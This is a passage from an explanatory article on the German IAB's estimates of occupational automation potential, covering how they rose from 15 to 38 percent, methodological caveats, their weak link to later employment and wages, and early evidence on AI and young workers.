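The study is only weak evidence about why Frey and Osborne's figure was high. They labelled an occupation automatable if machines could do every task in it. That criterion gives 0.4 percent when applied to Dengler and Matthes's judgements, so treating occupations as wholes cannot by itself explain a result of 47 percent. Frey and Osborne must also have expected more of machines, or their classifier must have labelled too many other occupations automatable. They did expect more in at least one large field, transport, where Dengler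 and Matthes gave bus drivers a potential of zero. The two studies' totals of 47 percent must therefore include different people, and a fair test would compare the studies occupation by occupation.

The choice of statistical model may be another cause. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021), a study of Austria, found that models predicting a yes or a no, like Frey and Osborne's, put many more jobs at high risk than models predicting a proportion. This holds even if both kinds of model allow for people in the same occupation doing different tasks.

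The word "overestimate" is also a problem, because Dengler and Matthes listed it among the article's main findings that approaches at the level of occupations overestimate automation probabilities, as if the 15 percent were the correct value. The 15 percent is also a count of people in whole occupations, each either above or below a cut-off. If the 47 percent came from a lower cut-off, the two figures differ only in where the cut-off is, and neither is more "task-based" than the other. Only the average of about 40 percent counts tasks, and it is much closer to 47 than to 15.

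## How the estimate was received, repeated and compared with employment

The IAB has repeated the 2015 calculation every three years, published the results for individual occupations on a website and used them to advise politicians. The share of employees in occupations with high substitution potential rose from 15 percent for 2013 to 38 percent for 2022. Over the same period, the number of employees in Germany grew from 29.4 million to 34.4 million, so the rise did not cause a general collapse in employment. It is much harder to establish whether the rise slowed the growth of particular occupations.

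### A measure of change or of risk

In June 2018 the Bundestag, the German parliament, set up a commission on vocational training in the digital world of work. Dengler spoke to one of its project groups as an outside expert in March 2019, when the latest share was 25 percent, and warned that this did not mean jobs would disappear on the same scale. Dengler expected occupations mostly to change rather than vanish, which would make training one of the greatest challenges.

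IAB researchers who apply the potentials to individual states interpret them similarly. In *Digitalisierung der Arbeitswelt*, a study of Berlin and Brandenburg, Kuhn and Seibert (2025) treated a high potential as a sign that working life would change. In *Sachsen-Anhalt im Strukturwandel*, Kropp, Theuer and Fritzsche (2026) used high potentials to identify districts of Saxony-Anhalt where workers may need more further training.

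Anyone can look up an occupation's automation potential on the Job-Futuromat, a website run by the IAB and the Federal Employment Agency. Users can also adjust the list of tasks to match their own job and see how the result changes. For individual users, this partly addresses the objection that the study gives everyone in an occupation the same profile, but the national figures still rely on the standard lists.

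Other users presented the technical potential as a risk. IBE Ludwigshafen's *Beschäftigungseffekte der Digitalisierung und KI* (2025), an article from an institute for employment research, takes automation potentials for IT occupations from the Job-Futuromat, ranging from 36 percent for IT managers to 86 percent for IT systems electronics technicians. It then describes work with many standardised processes as *gefährdet* ("at risk").

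The IAB has done this too. The summary of Dengler and Matthes's 2018 article describes the 15 percent as employees "at risk". In a short IAB report (2026), Ronald Bachmann and three co-authors equated a high share of routine tasks in an occupation with a high substitution potential, and called such occupations especially vulnerable to wage and employment losses. That may be true, but the 2015 study could not have shown it.

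The IAB observed that by 2024 people talked less about unemployment and more about whether machines could relieve shortages of skilled workers. It advised against expecting too much, since somebody has to plan, install and maintain AI systems and check their results. The shortage of IT specialists might even get worse if firms wanted more AI.

### From 15 to 38 percent

The IAB's 2024 update gives the following figures for the four rounds:

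| Year of the technology | Employees in high-potential occupations (millions) | Share of all employees (%) | Share in low-potential occupations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 4.41 | 15 | 40 |
| 2016 | 7.94 | 25 | 28 |
| 2019 | 11.34 | 34 | 25 |
| 2022 | 13.03 | 38 | 21 |

The share of employees in occupations with a potential above 70 percent grew to about two and a half times its earlier level, but the average potential rose much less. The German average was roughly 40 percent in 2013, estimated from the published bands. Kropp and colleagues put it at 55 percent, using the 2022 potentials and employment in 2024. The share grew faster because 7.4 million people worked in occupations with potentials between 50 and 70 percent in 2013. In many of these occupations, one or two more replaceable tasks were enough to move all their employees into the group above 70 percent.

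The increase has also slowed. The share rose by 10 percentage points in the first three years, 9 in the next three and 4 in the last three. In Saxony-Anhalt, the average potential rose by 8.7, 3.4 and 2.6 points. The latest round, which took account of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or program code), brought the smallest overall increase but affected different people than earlier rounds had.

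| Requirement level | 2016 (%) | 2019 (%) | 2022 (%) | Change since 2013 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers | 58 | 58.9 | 57.1 | +11.1 |
| Skilled workers | 54 | 58.1 | 61.6 | +16.2 |
| Specialists | 40 | 44.6 | 49.7 | +16.3 |
| Experts | 24 | 26.1 | 35.8 | +17.0 |

(The 2019 column is calculated from the 2022 levels and the changes that the IAB published.)

Between 2013 and 2016 the potential rose most for helpers, by 12 percentage points, and least for experts, by about 6. Dengler attributed the increase to four technologies that had become ready for the market: mobile robots that work alongside people, self-learning programs, early uses of 3D printing, and virtual reality. Robots could now pick goods in a warehouse and load machines, for example. Among occupational segments, transport and logistics had the largest rise, 20 points, although the coders still did not count driving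 on roads as replaceable.

From 2019 to 2022 the pattern reversed, and the potential rose more at higher requirement levels. Generative AI could now write code, so the potential of software developers rose by about 30 percentage points. It rose from 20 to 40 percent for journalists and writers, and from 50 to 88 percent for fashion designers. The coders judged that machines could meet all the core requirements for voice actors who dub films. Experts still had the lowest average potential of the four levels.

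Newer reports about AI can make that order look wrong. Zehr's article in the weekly *Die Zeit*, *Wie ersetzbar ist Ihr Job durch KI?* (2026), reported from data on 400 occupations that the people affected were those with long university courses and high pay. The article was about AI, whereas the IAB also counts factory robots and ordinary software. This probably explains why manufacturing occupations, at 88 percent, still had the highest potential of any segment in 2022.

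### New technology, changed jobs and a new classification

An occupation's potential can rise because machines can do more of the same tasks or because its list of core requirements changes. Group averages can also change because people move between occupations or because the agency sorts occupations differently.

New technology clearly changed the estimate for dental technicians. In 2013 the coders thought a machine could do one of the occupation's seven core requirements, making wax models. The requirements were the same in 2022, but the coders now counted all of them except implant work as replaceable, so the potential rose from 14 to 86 percent. Dengler had already described how 3D printers could make dentures to fit individual patients.

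The potential of the official occupational group that contains dental technicians rose even further, from 20 to 93 percent, partly because the occupations in the group changed. In 2013 the group also contained orthodontic technicians, with a potential of 25 percent. By 2022 dental laboratory assistants, with a potential of 100 percent, had replaced them. Each of the two occupations in the group counts for half of its average.

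A group's potential can also fall because the occupations in it change. The potential of one group of IT support specialists fell from 52 percent in 2013 to 28 percent in 2022 because an occupation with a potential of 75 percent was no longer in the group. The group's customer support occupation had a potential of 29 percent in 2013, and all five occupations in the group in 2022 had potentials between 27 and 30 percent. These figures are not evidence that IT support itself had become harder to automate.

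In other occupations the work changed, or at least its official description did. The potential for cemetery workers fell from 60 to 44 percent because cutting hedges and clearing snow became core requirements. For sales staff in medical supply shops, taking payments and receiving goods were no longer core requirements. In nursing, the potential fell between 2013 and 2016, mainly because administrative tasks made up a smaller share of the work.

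The IAB attributes the increase mainly to technology and much less to changed task profiles. Of the 4,316 occupations listed in both 2019 and 2022, 2,234 had the same potential in each year. Movement of workers between occupations also had little effect. Kropp and colleagues calculated that Saxony-Anhalt's average in 2022 would have been 54.6 percent instead of 53.1 percent if every occupation had kept its share of employment.

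However, "technology" here means the coders' judgment of what machines can do. If the coders became more generous from one round to the next, the figures would rise even if machines had not improved.

A 2020 revision of the occupational classification complicates the comparison by requirement level, because it moved some jobs from the skilled level to the helper and specialist levels. The IAB therefore advises readers to treat the helpers' potential as roughly unchanged since 2019, not as having fallen by 1.8 points. Either way, skilled workers had the highest potential in 2022, having slightly overtaken helpers, so the finding that vocational training gave no protection on average still held. The revision did not affect the occupational segments.

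The next estimate on the three-year cycle would be for 2025. A search in early December 2026 found no such estimate, and Kropp and colleagues still used the 2022 potentials in their 2026 study. Bachmann and his co-authors gave a share of 36 percent for 2024, citing the employment agency's statistics, but presented no new coding. If the agency still used the 2022 potentials, the drop from 38 percent does not measure any change in what machines can do.

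The 2022 coding predates today's AI. When the IAB published it in March 2024, the institute described AI-written programs as still quite prone to error and thought generative AI could not yet argue systematically. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, especially at programming, so the 2022 potentials are probably too low for many expert occupations and are not a reliable measure of what AI can do in 2026.

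### Employment in occupations with high potentials

In the 2024 update, the IAB wrote that substitution potentials had so far been closely related to later employment, which grew more slowly on average in occupations with higher potentials. It based this on two of its own publications, from 2018 and 2020, but gave no figure for the strength of the relationship and left open whether it still held. Employment in an occupation can grow slowly without any loss of jobs, and for reasons unrelated to automation.

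Kropp and colleagues used the same measure over a longer period. For occupations with more than 100 employees in Saxony-Anhalt, they compared the potential in 2013 with the change in the number of employees from 2013 to 2024. Employment grew slightly more in occupations with higher potentials. The relationship was statistically significant, but so weak that they considered it negligible. For Germany as a whole, they described the relationship as negative but not very pronounced, which is much more cautious than "closely related".

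Warehouse helpers explain much of the result for Saxony-Anhalt. Their potential was already 66 percent in 2013, yet their number had grown by 5,700 by 2024. Kropp and colleagues cited online shopping as an example of how new services can create jobs in logistics. An occupation with a high potential can therefore grow rapidly. Automation may still have reduced the demand for warehouse workers, since employers might have hired even more people if machines had been less capable.

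The number of teachers fell sharply, although their work is hard to automate. Kropp and colleagues think this is probably because the state started making teachers civil servants again, which removes them from the statistics on employees subject to social insurance. Those teachers kept their jobs, but their absence from the data makes employment in low-potential occupations look worse than it was, so the slightly positive relationship may be partly an artefact.

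The calculation with constant employment shares gives the opposite result. Saxony-Anhalt's average potential would have been 1.5 points higher if each occupation had kept its share of employment, so on balance employment shifted slightly towards occupations that are harder to automate. Both effects are small, so the 2013 potentials seem to have been of little use for predicting which occupations in the state would grow.

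Kropp and colleagues also compared Germany's 50 labour market regions. Employment did not shift more between occupational segments in regions with higher potentials, but these regions scored slightly higher on a second indicator, which adds up the percentage changes in each segment's share. The researchers called this effect small, at about 2 percent of the indicator's range, but did not state what difference in potential it corresponds to. If it is the effect of one percentage point, a region with a potential 10 points higher would differ by about a fifth of the range, which is not negligible.

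In a companion study of Thuringia, the IAB (2026) also concluded that digitalisation leads to hardly any loss of employment, even where it changes occupations considerably.

### Wages and the decline of routine work

Bachmann and his co-authors examined what happens when the tasks in an occupation change. They measured routine work from surveys in which workers reported their tasks, and did not use the substitution potential. Their wage data cover West German men in full-time work from 1985 to 2010, before the first IAB estimate. They left women out because relatively few were in paid work in the 1980s, which would have distorted the comparison.

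They divided the tasks into routine, nonroutine manual and nonroutine cognitive, and calculated the share of each in 53 occupational fields. The share of routine tasks was about 38 percent in 1985 and fell by 7.8 percentage points by 2006. Changes within occupations accounted for 5.8 points of this fall, and movement between occupations for 2. From 2012 to 2018 the share fell by another 2.6 points, slightly more than half of it because of movement between occupations.

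In occupations that began with many routine tasks and then gained many nonroutine cognitive ones, wages grew by about 26 percent relative to nonroutine manual occupations. In occupations whose tasks hardly changed, the difference was between minus 1 and plus 5 percent. Employment rose slightly in the first group and fell in the second.

Bachmann and colleagues concluded that adaptation within occupations is decisive and recommended more support for further training. Their statistical model allows for lasting differences between individual workers, so the wage gap is not simply due to more able men having worked in the occupations that changed. But demand for some occupations may have been growing anyway, which could have raised wages and given firms a reason to reorganise the work. The gap is therefore not a reliable estimate of what workers would gain if their occupation changed.

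The study also shows why routine shares and the IAB's substitution potentials are not interchangeable. Routine tasks declined markedly in accounting, among other fields, between 1985 and 2006, yet Kropp and colleagues give accounting specialists a potential of 92 percent in 2022. Technology had improved in the meantime, and the two measures use different lists of tasks.

### AI and younger workers

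The most recent German evidence is an IAB press release of 13 October 2026, *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen*. It compares full-time employment since 2022 in occupations with high and low *KI-Betroffenheit* (the degree to which AI affects them). It does not explain how the researchers measured *KI-Betroffenheit*, so the results do not test the substitution potential.

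Employment did better overall in the more exposed occupations. It grew by almost 6 percentage points more there among people aged 30 to 39, and by about 5 points more among those aged 40 to 64. Among people aged 20 to 29, it did worse in the more exposed occupations. According to *KI und Berufseinstieg*, an article on the study in the trade magazine *manage it*, full-time employment in this age group fell by 3.8 percent in highly exposed occupations and by 2.6 percent in the others.

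The negative relationship for the youngest group has strengthened over time but is not statistically significant. The IAB researchers thought that Germany's weak economy had done much more to reduce young people's employment. Although much of the public debate had been about young graduates, the researchers saw a possible warning sign in manufacturing and in occupations that do not usually require a degree, where higher exposure went together with falling employment among people in their twenties.

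The ifo Institut's *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026), a press release from the Munich economic research institute, makes a stronger claim. It presents an indicator that compares employment and hiring by age in 140 occupations. Employment of young people starting their careers was falling in occupations highly exposed to AI but stable among young starters overall. Like the IAB, the ifo Institut saw no broad loss of jobs to AI so far. The two institutes disagree about how much of beginners' difficulty is due to AI. This is hard to settle in a weak economy, because firms short of orders often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

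Researchers could not have found this pattern using the substitution potential, since it is the same for beginners and experienced workers in an occupation. Kropp and colleagues also found hardly any difference between the average potentials of age groups in Saxony-Anhalt. If firms use AI mainly for the simpler tasks they used to give beginners, researchers need data on who does which tasks within an occupation to detect this change.
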